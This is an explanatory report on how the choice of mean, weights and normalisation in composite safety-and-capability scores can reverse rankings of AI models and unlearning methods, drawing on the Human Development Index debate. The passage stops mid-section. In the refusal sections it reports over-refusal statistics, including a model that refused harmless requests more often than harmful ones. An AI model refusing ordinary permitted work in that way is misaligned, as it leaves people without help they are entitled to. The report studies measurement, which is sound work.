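# How combining safety and capability metrics into one score can reverse the ranking of methods

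## What a combined safety and capability score is made of

A combined safety and capability score is a single number computed from several measurements of an AI system, at least one of harm and at least one of usefulness. Researchers use such scores to rank whole models and to rank techniques for changing a model, such as refusal training (which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests), steering (which shifts a model's internal activations while it runs) and unlearning (which tries to remove particular knowledge after training). In this report, "method" means anything such a score ranks, whether a model, a training technique or a filter. Two evaluators with the same measurements can pick different winners, because the measurements don't determine how much usefulness a given reduction in harm is worth.

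Statisticians have built composite indicators for decades, mostly to compare countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual, describes a composite indicator as individual indicators compiled into one index on the basis of an underlying model. If a language model refuses 90% of harmful requests and correctly answers 60% of the questions on a knowledge test, 90 and 60 are the component scores. Their plain average, 75, is a composite score.

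### Why evaluators merge the two kinds of measurement

Some useless models get top scores when only safety is measured. For example, a model that refuses every request would not help anyone build a weapon, and a model that outputs gibberish would not leak secrets.

The gibberish case is common in unlearning. Ordinary training makes a model more likely to produce a given text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning technique, reverses the training update to make that text less likely. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, a report on an unlearning competition, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out that this process has no limit, so the model can end up producing nonsense for every input and still score high on forgetting. They therefore also tested each model after unlearning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check that it had kept some useful ability.

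Refusals have the same problem. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. The models refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same prompts. To measure how well each model separated risky prompts from harmless ones, the team used Youden's J, which here amounts to the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. J is itself a composite score that weights the two rates equally. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 came first on J, at 0.787, but seventh by refusals, so a ranking by refusals puts it below six models that are worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The difference can even be negative. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 54.5% of the harmful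 requests and 74.8% of the harmless ones.

The other reason for merging measurements is to rank entries on a leaderboard. Ramakrishna and colleagues received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams and had to name a winner, so they averaged three measurements to get "a single numeric score to compare all submissions". *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, combines four measures of safety and helpfulness into an Overall Score for much the same purpose.

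*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) also tests for usefulness, to avoid overrating models that refuse indiscriminately, but it reports those results in separate columns instead of combining them with the safety results. According to the OECD handbook, statisticians also disagree about combining indicators. Some think a single score captures something real and attracts press attention, while others stop at the list of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The weights do depend on somebody's judgement, but a reader who has to pick one model from a table of separate columns will also weigh the columns, without writing the weights down.

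### From raw measurements to a rank

The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* gives a fixed order for building a composite score. The arithmetic steps are to choose the components, point them all in the same direction, bring them to a common scale, weight them, combine them, and sort by the result.

Choosing the components can already decide the winner. *SLIM* (2026) introduces a technique for merging several trained models into one and compares it with ten others by an average over five domains, one of them safety. With safety measured as the refusal rate on harmful prompts, the new technique came first on a Llama model. It also refused 16.3% of harmless prompts, more than any rival. When the evaluators replaced the safety component with one that counts both kinds of error, it dropped to second. (On a Gemma model the same replacement left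 it where it was, in fourth place.)

Components with similar names can measure different things. Wang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. The rank correlation between two of the benchmarks was 0.02, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. One of the two tests how a model judges records of other agents' behaviour, while the other tests what the model does when it acts as an agent itself, which may explain the low correlation. Either benchmark could still be used as "the safety score" in a composite.

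Next comes orientation: whether a component counts successes, so that higher is better, or failures, so that lower is better. An evaluator has to flip the failures before adding anything up, usually by subtracting them from 1 or from 100. Which way a component should point is sometimes a real question. Most composites treat capability as a good. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for assessments under the European Union's code of practice for AI, treats it as a danger, on the thought that the same readiness to do harm matters more in an abler model. With s for safety, c for a published capability index and w for a weight that the user sets, its formula is

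score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0.5, a model with safety 80 and capability 60 scores about 57. If its capability rises to 80 and its safety stays at 80, its score falls to 40. The same improvement would raise the usual kind of composite score.

Normalisation means rescaling the components so that they can be combined. A common form, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest value in the group from each value and divides by the range, so the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. Accuracies of 60, 61 and 62% become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a gap of two percentage points covers the whole scale.

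A component's nominal weight is the number written in the formula. Its effective weight is how much it moves the composite across the methods being compared, and the two can differ widely. If safety and capability each get half the weight, but the methods' safety scores range from 40 to 95 while their capability scores all lie between 70 and 72, the ranking follows safety almost entirely. As the OECD handbook notes, equal weights are still weights, so leaving the weights out of the formula is also a choice of weights.

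The handbook also warns against reading weights as importance. In an average, they work as exchange rates, setting how much capability a method can lose for each point of safety it gains and still keep the same score (economists call this the marginal rate of substitution). In a plain weighted average with weights of 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on capability, a one-point gain in safety offsets a three-point loss in capability anywhere on the scale.

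The aggregation rule turns the weighted components into one number. The usual rules are the arithmetic mean (add and divide), the geometric mean (multiply and take a root) and the harmonic mean (average the reciprocals and invert the result). Some evaluators first set a minimum on one component and exclude any method that falls below it, whatever its other scores. The last step is to sort the methods by score, which discards the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 and a lead of 0.5 produce the same ranking.

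### Compensability, dominance and two kinds of reversal

Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. In the OECD handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. The arithmetic mean is 6 for both. The geometric mean, which allows less compensation, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

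An arithmetic mean with positive weights can rank a system that fails completely on a critical component above one that doesn't. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has a short proof that also applies to AI safety. If the critical component has weight w, system A, which scores 0 on that component and 1 on everything else, has a composite of 1 − w. System B, which scores b on every component, has a composite of b. A therefore ranks above B whenever b is less than 1 − w. For example, with half the weight on safety, a perfectly capable but totally unsafe model scores 0.5 and beats a model that scores 0.4 on both safety and capability. The proof uses extreme systems and doesn't establish how often real ones resemble them. But because a high composite doesn't show that a system meets a safety requirement, evaluators have to check the requirement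 separately.

Some comparisons need no exchange rate. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. For example, a method with 90 for safety and 60 for capability dominates a method with 85 and 60. The dominating method ranks higher under every increasing rule (one in which the composite rises whenever one component rises and the others stay fixed), whatever the weights. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, runs a similar check. It varies the normalisation and the averaging rule, among other choices, and looks for pairs of countries whose order never changes.

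Where neither method dominates, the order can turn over without any change in what the two methods do. A reversal by rule happens when the formula changes and the measurements don't:

- Method A scores 0.90 for safety and 0.30 for capability; method B scores 0.55 on both.
- The arithmetic mean puts A first (0.60 against 0.55), the geometric mean B (0.55 against 0.52).

Changing the rule for combining metrics can greatly alter real rankings. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on a United Nations index of technological achievement, with equal weights throughout. South Korea ranks fifth with the arithmetic mean and sixteenth with the geometric mean, while Belgium moves from fourteenth to ninth. Korea's scores were uneven, with many patents but very little internet use and royalty income compared with the leaders.

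A reversal by set happens under one and the same formula, when a third method enters or leaves the comparison. The handbook's example uses the Borda rule, which gives each of four candidates 3, 2, 1 or 0 points according to its place on each indicator:

- Three indicators order the candidates c, b, a, d; two order them b, a, d, c; two order them a, d, c, b. The totals are 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d.
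- Strike out d, which came last, and score the remaining three with 2, 1 or 0 points. Now c has 8, b has 7 and a has 6.

Removing the lowest-ranked method therefore reversed the order of the other three. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described this kind of reversal in 1983 in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used decision procedure. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies the point to language model leaderboards and argues that a leaderboard with more than 50 models and only three to five truly independent dimensions of measurement is vulnerable to it. Such a reversal can happen only when a method's score depends on which other methods are present, as it does with Borda points and min-max scaling, so it can't happen with a plain average of raw percentages.

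### Eight ways to make a model forget

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning techniques in *OpenUnlearning*. Their comparison is a good test case because they published the component scores along with the composite. They started with a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, that had learned facts about 200 invented authors from TOFU, a collection with 20 questions and answers per author. Each technique had to make the model forget some of those authors and remember the rest. The team computed three components, each between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better.

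The forgetting score combines four measures of how much knowledge the model retains: how little of an answer it must be given before it can complete the rest, how many words of the answer it reproduces exactly, how much probability it assigns to a reworded version of the correct answer, and how probable that version is relative to a similar wrong one. Higher values on all four mean less forgetting, so the team subtracted each from 1 and took the harmonic mean of the results.

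The privacy score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to infer whether a given text was in its training data. The team ran four such attacks and scored how closely the treated model's results matched those of a model never trained on the deleted data. A technique can lose points by removing too little, so that the attacks still find traces of the text, or by removing too much, so that the model behaves too oddly on the deleted text to resemble one that was never trained on it.

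Retained utility combines the model's performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts with a check that its sentences aren't gibberish. The team divided these scores by the untreated model's, so the untreated model gets exactly 1.

The table also includes two reference models, whose correct places in the ranking are known beforehand. The untreated model has forgotten nothing, so it belongs at the bottom. The retrained model was trained on everything except the data to forget, and every technique is meant to imitate it.

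| Method | What it does | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Makes the unwanted answers less probable, allowing for their length | .32 | .63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | Scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted text | .47 | .50 | .61 |
| UNDIAL | Trains the model on its own outputs, with the unwanted words marked down | .27 | .48 | .78 |
| AltPO | Teaches plausible invented answers in place of the real ones | .63 | .06 | .95 |
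| IdkNLL | Trains the model to reply "I don't know" | .08 | .17 | .93 |
| NPO | Makes the unwanted answers less probable than they were in the original model | .52 | .06 | .99 |
| IdkDPO | Trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer | .56 | .06 | .95 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent on the unwanted data, ordinary training on the rest | .97 | .003 | .79 |
| *Untreated model* | | 0 | .10 | 1.00 |
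| *Retrained model* | | .31 | 1.00 | .99 |

The retrained model scores only .31 for forgetting because a model that has never been trained on information about an author still guesses common words correctly and doesn't strongly favor either a right or a wrong answer of similar form. Ignorance therefore doesn't score 1 on this component, and the scores of the six techniques that exceed .31 reflect more than missing knowledge. GradDiff has the highest forgetting score, but its privacy score is lower than the untreated model's.

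The team combined the three components into a harmonic mean with equal weights. SimNPO came first with .53, RMU second with .52 and GradDiff last with .009. Each technique got 27 tuning trials, and the team picked the best trial by forgetting and utility alone, since a developer in practice would have no retrained model against which to measure privacy. The ranking therefore partly reflects privacy, which the techniques were not tuned for.

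### What dominance settles

Dominance determines which method ranks higher in three of the 28 pairs that the eight methods form. SimNPO beats both UNDIAL and IdkNLL on all three components. AltPO beats IdkDPO on forgetting and ties with it on the other two components to the two decimals in the table, but a difference in the third decimal could mean that AltPO does not dominate IdkDPO.

In each of the other 25 pairs, each method leads on at least one component, so either can rank higher under some increasing rule. Putting nearly all the weight on a component where a method leads will rank it higher, but a much less extreme weighting is often enough. RMU scores higher than UNDIAL under equal weights (.527 against .510), but UNDIAL scores higher when utility gets half the weight and the other two components get a quarter each (.578 against .548). NPO and IdkDPO tie exactly on the rounded figures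 under an equal-weight arithmetic mean, because one's lead in forgetting equals the other's lead in utility. Any difference between the weights on those two components breaks the tie.

Five of the eight methods, SimNPO, RMU, AltPO, NPO and GradDiff, are not dominated by any other. Each of the five ranks first in a plain weighted average for some choice of positive weights. NPO, sixth in the published order, ranks first with weights of 0.19 on forgetting, 0.01 on privacy and 0.80 on utility. Nobody would propose those weights, but nothing in the table rules them out. GradDiff can move up without such unusual weights. It goes from last place to second if the arithmetic mean replaces the harmonic mean, and to first if the harmonic mean stays but leaves out privacy, as Dorna and colleagues themselves report.

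Dominance doesn't settle how the reference models rank either. The retrained model, which all eight techniques are meant to approximate, dominates only UNDIAL and IdkNLL. It doesn't even dominate the untreated model, which has forgotten nothing, because its utility is .99 and the untreated model's is 1.00. The retrained model should clearly rank higher of the two, but to get that ranking from the numbers, an evaluator needs a rule that accepts a .01 loss of utility in exchange for forgetting.

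## Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

An averaging rule, together with its weights, fixes how much utility a method may lose for a given gain in forgetting. Write s for safety and c for capability, both between 0 and 1 with higher values better, and w for the weight on safety, which leaves 1 − w for capability. The three usual rules are:

- Arithmetic mean: A = ws + (1 − w)c
- Geometric mean: G = s^w × c^(1−w)
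- Harmonic mean: H = 1 / (w/s + (1 − w)/c)

A model with safety .30 and capability .90, weighted equally, has an arithmetic mean of .60, a geometric mean of .52 and a harmonic mean of .45. The three means are equal when the two scores are equal. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is always the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest, and the gaps grow as the scores move apart. With more components, each gets its own weight, and the weights add up to 1.

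All three belong to one family, the power means:

M = (w × s^p + (1 − w) × c^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two scores, which is .30 for this model. An evaluator can also use other values of p. For example, the same model scores .56 at p = 0.5 and .37 at p = −3.

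Economists usually label the family by its elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one component can replace another. *On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) sets out a version in which p = 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean, 1/2 for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum.

### Exchange rates and equal-score curves

The exchange rate at any point is the slope of the composite in s divided by its slope in c, because that is the ratio at which a tiny loss of capability cancels a tiny gain in safety:

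- For the arithmetic mean the slopes are w and 1 − w, so the rate is w/(1 − w).
- For the geometric mean they are wG/s and (1 − w)G/c, so the rate is w/(1 − w) × (c/s).
- For the harmonic mean they are wH²/s² and (1 − w)H²/c², so the rate is w/(1 − w) × (c/s)².

For any other p, the last factor is (c/s)^(1−p). With equal weights, w/(1 − w) is 1, so only that factor remains. The table shows how many points of capability offset one point of safety under each rule.

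| Safety | Capability | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .90 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| .60 | .60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .90 | .30 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

These rates hold only for very small changes. If safety rises from .30 to .31 in the first row, capability can fall without lowering the score by .01 under the arithmetic mean, about .03 under the geometric mean and about .08 under the harmonic mean.

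The harmonic mean gives more weight to the weaker component, which in a very cautious model is capability. Suppose one model scores .95 on safety and .30 on capability, and another scores .60 and .40. The arithmetic mean ranks the safer model first (.63 against .50), as does the geometric mean (.53 against .49). The harmonic mean ranks it second (.46 against .48), because the other model's 10-point lead in capability outweighs its 35-point deficit in safety. An evaluator who picks the harmonic mean to be strict about safety will therefore give safety less weight than capability wherever safety is the higher score.

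On a plot of safety against capability, a curve through all the points with the same composite score shows how much each mean lets a gain in one metric offset a loss in the other. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, an article about summarising computer benchmarks, calls these curves iso-mean lines. On ordinary axes, the line is straight for the arithmetic mean but curved for the geometric and harmonic means. The geometric line is straight on logarithmic axes, and the harmonic line is straight on reciprocal axes.

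The geometric and harmonic means limit how much high capability can compensate for low safety. Suppose the two have equal weights, capability is perfect and the composite has to reach .50. Under the arithmetic mean, a safety score of zero is enough. The geometric mean requires .25, the harmonic mean .33 and the minimum .50. A harmonic mean can never exceed any one component divided by that component's weight, so with three equal weights, the composite is at most three times the lowest score.

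### The unlearning table under all three rules

That ceiling explains why GradDiff came last in the comparison by Dorna and colleagues. Its privacy score is .003, so its harmonic mean can't be above about .009, which is what it got. The table below recomputes the composite from the rounded component scores, with equal weights throughout. The harmonic column gives the published values, and ranks are in brackets.

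| Method | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | .65 (1) | .59 (1) | .53 (1) |
| RMU | .53 (4) | .52 (2) | .52 (2) |
| UNDIAL | .51 (7) | .47 (3) | .42 (3) |
| AltPO | .55 (3) | .33 (4) | .15 (4) |
| IdkNLL | .39 (8) | .23 (7) | .15 (5) |
| NPO | .52 (5=) | .31 (6) | .15 (6) |
| IdkDPO | .52 (5=) | .32 (5) | .14 (7) |
| GradDiff | .59 (2) | .13 (8) | .009 (8) |
| *Retrained model* | .77 | .67 | .58 |
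| *Untreated model* | .37 | 0 | 0 |

GradDiff ranks second under the arithmetic mean but last under the other two, solely because of its privacy score. If it had AltPO's privacy score of .06, with its forgetting (.97) and utility (.79) unchanged, its arithmetic mean would rise by only .02 and it would stay second. Its geometric mean would rise from .13 to .36 and its harmonic mean from .009 to .16, moving it from eighth place to fourth under both. A privacy score of .06 is still very poor, lower than the untreated model's .10.

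At GradDiff's current scores, one point of privacy is worth one point of forgetting under the arithmetic mean, about 300 under the geometric and roughly 100,000 under the harmonic. To tie with SimNPO, GradDiff would need a privacy score of .19, .26 or .29 respectively. SimNPO's own privacy score is .63, so GradDiff could tie under any of the three means without matching it on privacy. The means differ far more in how they treat a score close to zero than in the privacy score GradDiff would need for first place.

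SimNPO ranks first under all three means, but its lead over RMU shrinks from .12 under the arithmetic mean to .06 under the geometric and less than .01 under the harmonic. The lead shrinks because RMU's scores are fairly even (.47, .50 and .61), while SimNPO's run from .32 to 1.00. On the rounded figures, RMU overtakes SimNPO at about p = −1.1, so an evaluator who wanted slightly more balance than the harmonic mean (p = −1) provides would rank RMU first. RMU leads by .52 to .48 at p = −2 and by .47 to .32 under the minimum.

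The two reference models don't help to choose between the rules, since all three put the retrained model at the top and the untreated one at the bottom. (Under the arithmetic mean it is close: the untreated model has .37 and IdkNLL .39.)

The choice of mean can reverse a ranking even when no score is near zero. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, use the same three-part harmonic mean to compare ways of updating a model's weights during unlearning. In their test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient difference with the standard AdamW optimiser scored .56 for forgetting, .78 for privacy and .45 for utility. RMU with an optimiser called Sophia scored .84, .71 and .36. The harmonic mean ranks gradient difference higher, by .57 to .56, but the arithmetic mean ranks RMU higher, by .64 to .60, as does the geometric mean, by .60 to .58. RMU falls behind under the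 harmonic mean because that mean penalises its low utility score more heavily.

When every component is high, however, the choice of mean may make no difference. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to look up safety rules only when a request seems to call for them. They compared six methods by a harmonic mean of safety, willingness to answer harmless prompts, and reasoning. Almost all the component scores were between 70 and 99%, and the lowest was 66%. Switching to the arithmetic mean does not change the ranking of the six methods at any of the three model sizes, because the exchange rates between components are modest. On the smallest model, the method with the least even scores has 66% for safety and 92% for willingness to answer, and the harmonic mean's exchange rate between them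 is about 2, not 100,000.

### The case for the harmonic mean

Most evaluators who choose the harmonic mean do so because, as Dorna and colleagues write, "a high final score demands strong performance in all constituent parts". They also use the harmonic mean to score the metrics themselves on faithfulness (distinguishing models that know the facts from models that don't) and robustness (staying stable when someone tampers with the model). A metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust but uninformative, so an arithmetic mean would overrate it.

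The argument is correct, because the ceiling prevents a method with a privacy score of .003 from getting a high composite. But it supports the geometric mean too, and every power mean below it. It also concerns only the top of the ranking, where a high composite implies that no component is very low. Among methods with low composites, the score implies only that at least one component is low, and the harmonic mean makes poor use of the others.

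GradDiff is again the clearest case. If it had forgotten half as much, with a forgetting score of .48 instead of .97, its composite of .0089 would have changed only in the fifth decimal place. If its privacy score had doubled to .006, which is still negligible, its composite would have doubled too. When one component is that close to zero, the composite is about three times that component.

Whether the harmonic mean's sensitivity to a low component is a fault depends on how well the evaluator can measure that component. The methods in fourth to seventh place have published scores between .14 and .15. AltPO's privacy score is reported as .06, so the unrounded score could be anywhere from .055 to .065. Its harmonic mean could therefore be anywhere from .144 to .166, a wider range than the gap between fourth and seventh place. Rounding alone could reorder these methods. The same uncertainty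 changes AltPO's arithmetic mean by .003.

Measurement error is probably larger than rounding error here. The privacy score is a harmonic mean of four scores, one for each membership inference attack, so the composite can't exceed twelve times the lowest of the four. Dorna and colleagues tested how stable twelve unlearning metrics are when a model is compressed to 4-bit precision or trained again on the deleted data. The metrics based on those four attacks had the four lowest robustness scores, from .48 to .57, and the team warns against relying on them alone. The privacy score is built from these metrics, and it has the most influence on the composite for four of the eight methods (AltPO, NPO, IdkDPO and GradDiff).

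When a component is near zero, the geometric mean magnifies small errors in it more than the harmonic mean does, in absolute terms. If an error adds .01 to GradDiff's privacy score, the arithmetic mean rises by .003, the harmonic mean by .03 and the geometric mean by .08. A harmonic mean of three equally weighted components never magnifies a small error in one of them by more than a factor of three, but the slope of a geometric mean grows without bound as a component approaches zero. The harmonic mean is less sensitive to the other components, but choosing the geometric mean as a compromise doesn't solve the problem of low, noisy scores.

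### The dispute over the Human Development Index

Development economists have argued since 2010 about the same choice of mean. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head into a Human Development Index for each country. It rescales each measure to between 0 and 1 using a fixed minimum and maximum, and takes the logarithm of income first so that an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. UNDP used the arithmetic mean for the first twenty years and switched to the geometric mean in 2010. One reason it gave was that a country could no longer fully make up for a poor result in one dimension with a good result in another.

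UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean. In their worked example, Benin's three components are .628, .396 and .550, which give an index of .515. An arithmetic mean would give .525. The difference of .010 is ten times the rise in the global index during 2025, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts at .001.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, objected to how the index trades income against life expectancy. An index that combines the two implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income needed to keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. Ravallion calculated this price for every country. In Zimbabwe it was $0.51, so a policy that raised income there by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. In the richest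 countries the price was about $9,000. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average incomes differed only by a factor of 460. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

The 51 cents follows from the formula for the geometric exchange rate, which is proportional to the income component divided by the life-expectancy component. Zimbabwe's income of $176 a head was barely above the minimum of $163, so its income component was about .01. UNDP had wanted a weak component to count for more, but Zimbabwe's income counted for so much that life expectancy became nearly worthless by comparison. Similarly, if a model has excellent safety and almost no capability, a geometric mean gives further safety gains very little value relative to capability gains.

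Francisco Rodríguez, then UNDP's head of research, answered for the organization in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country ought to give health more weight after an HIV epidemic than before, which an arithmetic mean rules out. Anyone who accepts this also has to accept large differences in exchange rates. He denied that these rates were prices of life, because the index measures capabilities (what people are able to do with their lives), not welfare. The new formula also had little practical effect. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under it and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

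In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that UNDP could not both call the exchange rates irrelevant and defend the new formula for limiting substitution, because the degree of substitution is a property of those rates. He did not object to limiting substitution, but he preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which passes each component through a curve that flattens towards the top and then adds up the results. If the curve raises each component to a power p between 0 and 1, the index ranks countries exactly as the power mean with the same p does, so Ravallion was in effect proposing a mean between the arithmetic and the geometric.

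In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) argued for returning fully to the arithmetic mean. Under it, an extra year of life adds the same amount to the index in any country, and he thought a measure of human development should have this property. He also argued that the geometric mean can fail UNDP's own test that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed. If a country has components of .5, .4 and 0, and the first rises to .8, its geometric mean stays at 0, while its arithmetic mean rises from .3 to .4.

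Fleurbaey replied that it is reasonable for a year of life to add more to the index where people are richer and better educated, because anyone would rather live the extra year in those conditions. He argued that this doesn't make saving lives in poor countries less urgent, because urgency depends on how badly off people are and should be judged in a separate step that compares countries and gives priority to the worst off. He also recommended setting each zero at a level so bad that nothing else matters. If nobody can defend such a level, the analyst should check whether the conclusions hold with a different one.

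Few AI evaluations could meet that condition. UNDP sets its minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century fell below it. A model's refusal rate, by contrast, is zero when it complies with every harmful prompt in the test set, and a harder test set brings more models close to zero. GradDiff's privacy score is near zero because it removes too much, which is a real defect, but it is still useful to ask what the model has forgotten.

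Fleurbaey's separation of steps is also hard to maintain when people use the composite to make choices. Before ranking any techniques, Dorna and colleagues picked each one's best tuning trial by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. The exchange rate between forgetting and utility therefore helped decide which version of each technique entered the table. Ravallion's question, whether anyone would accept the rate if it were written down, applies directly to a score used this way.

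An index with sensible exchange rates can still rank countries implausibly. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed with Ravallion that Chakravarty's indices have better exchange rates than UNDP's, but found that UNDP's index ranks countries more plausibly. Zambrano traced the odd rates and the odd rankings to particular assumptions behind each index and showed how to build an index without those assumptions. An evaluator would do well to check both the exchange rates and the rankings.

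UNDP uses more than one kind of mean. Within the education component, it takes the arithmetic mean of the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect. Many poor countries have low adult figures but are working hard to enrol their children, and UNDP thinks progress in children's schooling should fully offset those figures. Full offsetting could also be appropriate within a safety component, for example between two test sets that cover the same kind of harm, even if nobody would let capability offset safety so freely.

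### Choosing a mean from what matters

Nematallah thinks that people argue about means because they confuse two uses. One is to estimate a typical value from repeated measurements, and for that the right mean depends on how the data are distributed. The other is to rank things. For ranking, the distribution is beside the point, and the right mean depends on which changes ought to count equally. The procedure for ranking is as follows:

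1. Decide which quantity ought to go up or down, and whether absolute or relative changes in it matter.
2. Find a related quantity that can be measured.
3. If relative changes matter, take the geometric mean of the measurements.
4. If absolute changes matter, take the arithmetic mean when the measured quantity is directly proportional to the one that matters, and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional.
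5. For an arithmetic or harmonic mean, take the weights from the constants of proportionality.

Suppose a program has several parts that run one after another, and an engineer measures the speed of each. The goal is to reduce total running time, so saving a second counts equally in every part. Because time is inversely proportional to speed, the engineer should average the speeds with a harmonic mean, weighted by the amount of work in each part.

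The answer changes for SPEC, a widely used suite of separate benchmark programs. On one Supermicro machine, the perlbench test takes 503 seconds and the x264 test takes 113. Perlbench isn't considered 4.5 times as important, and nobody needs to run the whole suite back to back, so a 10% improvement should count the same in either test. This calls for the geometric mean. Across more than 9,000 machines, the arithmetic and harmonic means largely agree. However, the Supermicro machine has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC machine, while the NEC machine's harmonic mean is 19% higher, so using the wrong mean could lead a buyer to choose the worse computer.

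The procedure's first step is hard to apply to safety and capability. The benchmark programs' results are all times, so they share a unit, but refusing to help with a weapon and solving an equation have no common unit unless someone chooses one. Relative changes need no unit, but they depend on what the evaluator counts. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% safe responses is an increase of about 1% in safe responses, or a 50% decrease in unsafe ones.

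Still, the procedure is a useful test of whether a proposed mean measures anything real. The arithmetic mean does if benefits and harms add up. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, and a harmful answer does 50 times as much damage as a useful answer does good, then safety contributes .01 × 50 = .50 to the expected value of a prompt and capability contributes .99, so the weights are about one third and two thirds. Under those assumptions, a very capable and rather unsafe model may deserve to rank first, and anyone who rejects that result should say which assumption is wrong.

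The harmonic mean is harder to justify in this way. Inverse proportionality would hold if the number of attempts mattered, since a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten. But nobody wants to add the attempts needed for a safe answer to the attempts needed for a correct one. A different kind of argument appeals to a preference for balanced scores. Nematallah counts reliance on human intuition among the mistakes in earlier work on means, whereas Fleurbaey treats a preference for balance as a legitimate value judgement. Nematallah has the better case for processor speeds, since total running time is a matter of fact. Combining safety and capability requires a value judgement, and the harmonic mean is one way of making it, though it doesn't follow from anything the evaluator has measured.

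The geometric mean fits some safety problems, such as those where a system is useful only if it withstands all of n independent attacks. If c is the system's capability and s is its chance of withstanding each attack, its chance of withstanding them all is s^n and its expected usefulness is c × s^n. Ranking systems by this product gives the same order as ranking them by a geometric mean with weights of n/(n + 1) on safety and 1/(n + 1) on capability. The weights are equal when there is one attack, and safety gets 99% of the weight when there are 100.

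## Counting harms or counting safe responses

An unsafe rate of 1% and a safe rate of 99% are the same fact, but averaging one can produce a different ranking from averaging the other. Suppose an evaluator compares two ways of making a model safer:

- Method A leaves 1% of responses unsafe and costs the model 10% of its capability.
- Method B leaves 4% unsafe and costs 4%.

The evaluator can average the success rates (.99 and .90 for A, .96 and .96 for B) and rank the highest average first, or average the failure rates (.01 and .10 for A, .04 and .04 for B) and rank the lowest first.

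| Mean | Successes, A and B | First | Failures, A and B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | .945, .960 | B | .055, .040 | B |
| Geometric | .944, .960 | B | .032, .040 | A |
| Harmonic | .943, .960 | B | .018, .040 | A |

The geometric and harmonic means give more weight to the smaller number, which is a method's worse result when the metrics count successes and its better result when they count failures. When failures are counted, method A's unsafe rate of 1% lowers its average so much that its 10% loss of capability has little effect.

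An evaluator who chooses the geometric mean to reward balance therefore rewards imbalance if the components count failures. A method with .01% unsafe responses and a 50% loss of capability has a geometric mean of .007, which is better than A's or B's. A method with 50% unsafe responses and a .01% loss of capability gets the same score.

The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking in both directions because the average of the failures is always 1 minus the average of the successes:

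w(1 − s) + (1 − w)(1 − c) = 1 − [ws + (1 − w)c]

Mathematicians call a rule with this property self-dual. The arithmetic mean is the only power mean that has it. If a method has safety 1 and capability 0, weighted equally, its failures are 0 and 1, the same two numbers. A self-dual mean of them must equal 1 minus itself, so it must be 1/2. The power mean of 0 and 1 is (1/2)^(1/p) when p is positive and 0 otherwise, so it equals 1/2 only when p is 1.

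Health economists have a similar problem when they measure inequality, and they distinguish attainment (such as survival) from shortfall (such as mortality). Suppose 98% of poor children and 99% of rich children survive in one country, and 80% and 88% in another. The first country is more equal by the ratio of survival rates (1.01 against 1.10) but less equal by the ratio of death rates (2 against 1.67). The difference between rich and poor children is the same size for survival and death, at 1 percentage point in the first country and 8 in the second.

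### A reversal in published results

Wang and colleagues compared their own training algorithm, IFPO, with GRPO, the standard algorithm it modifies. On a model with four billion parameters, the failure rates were:

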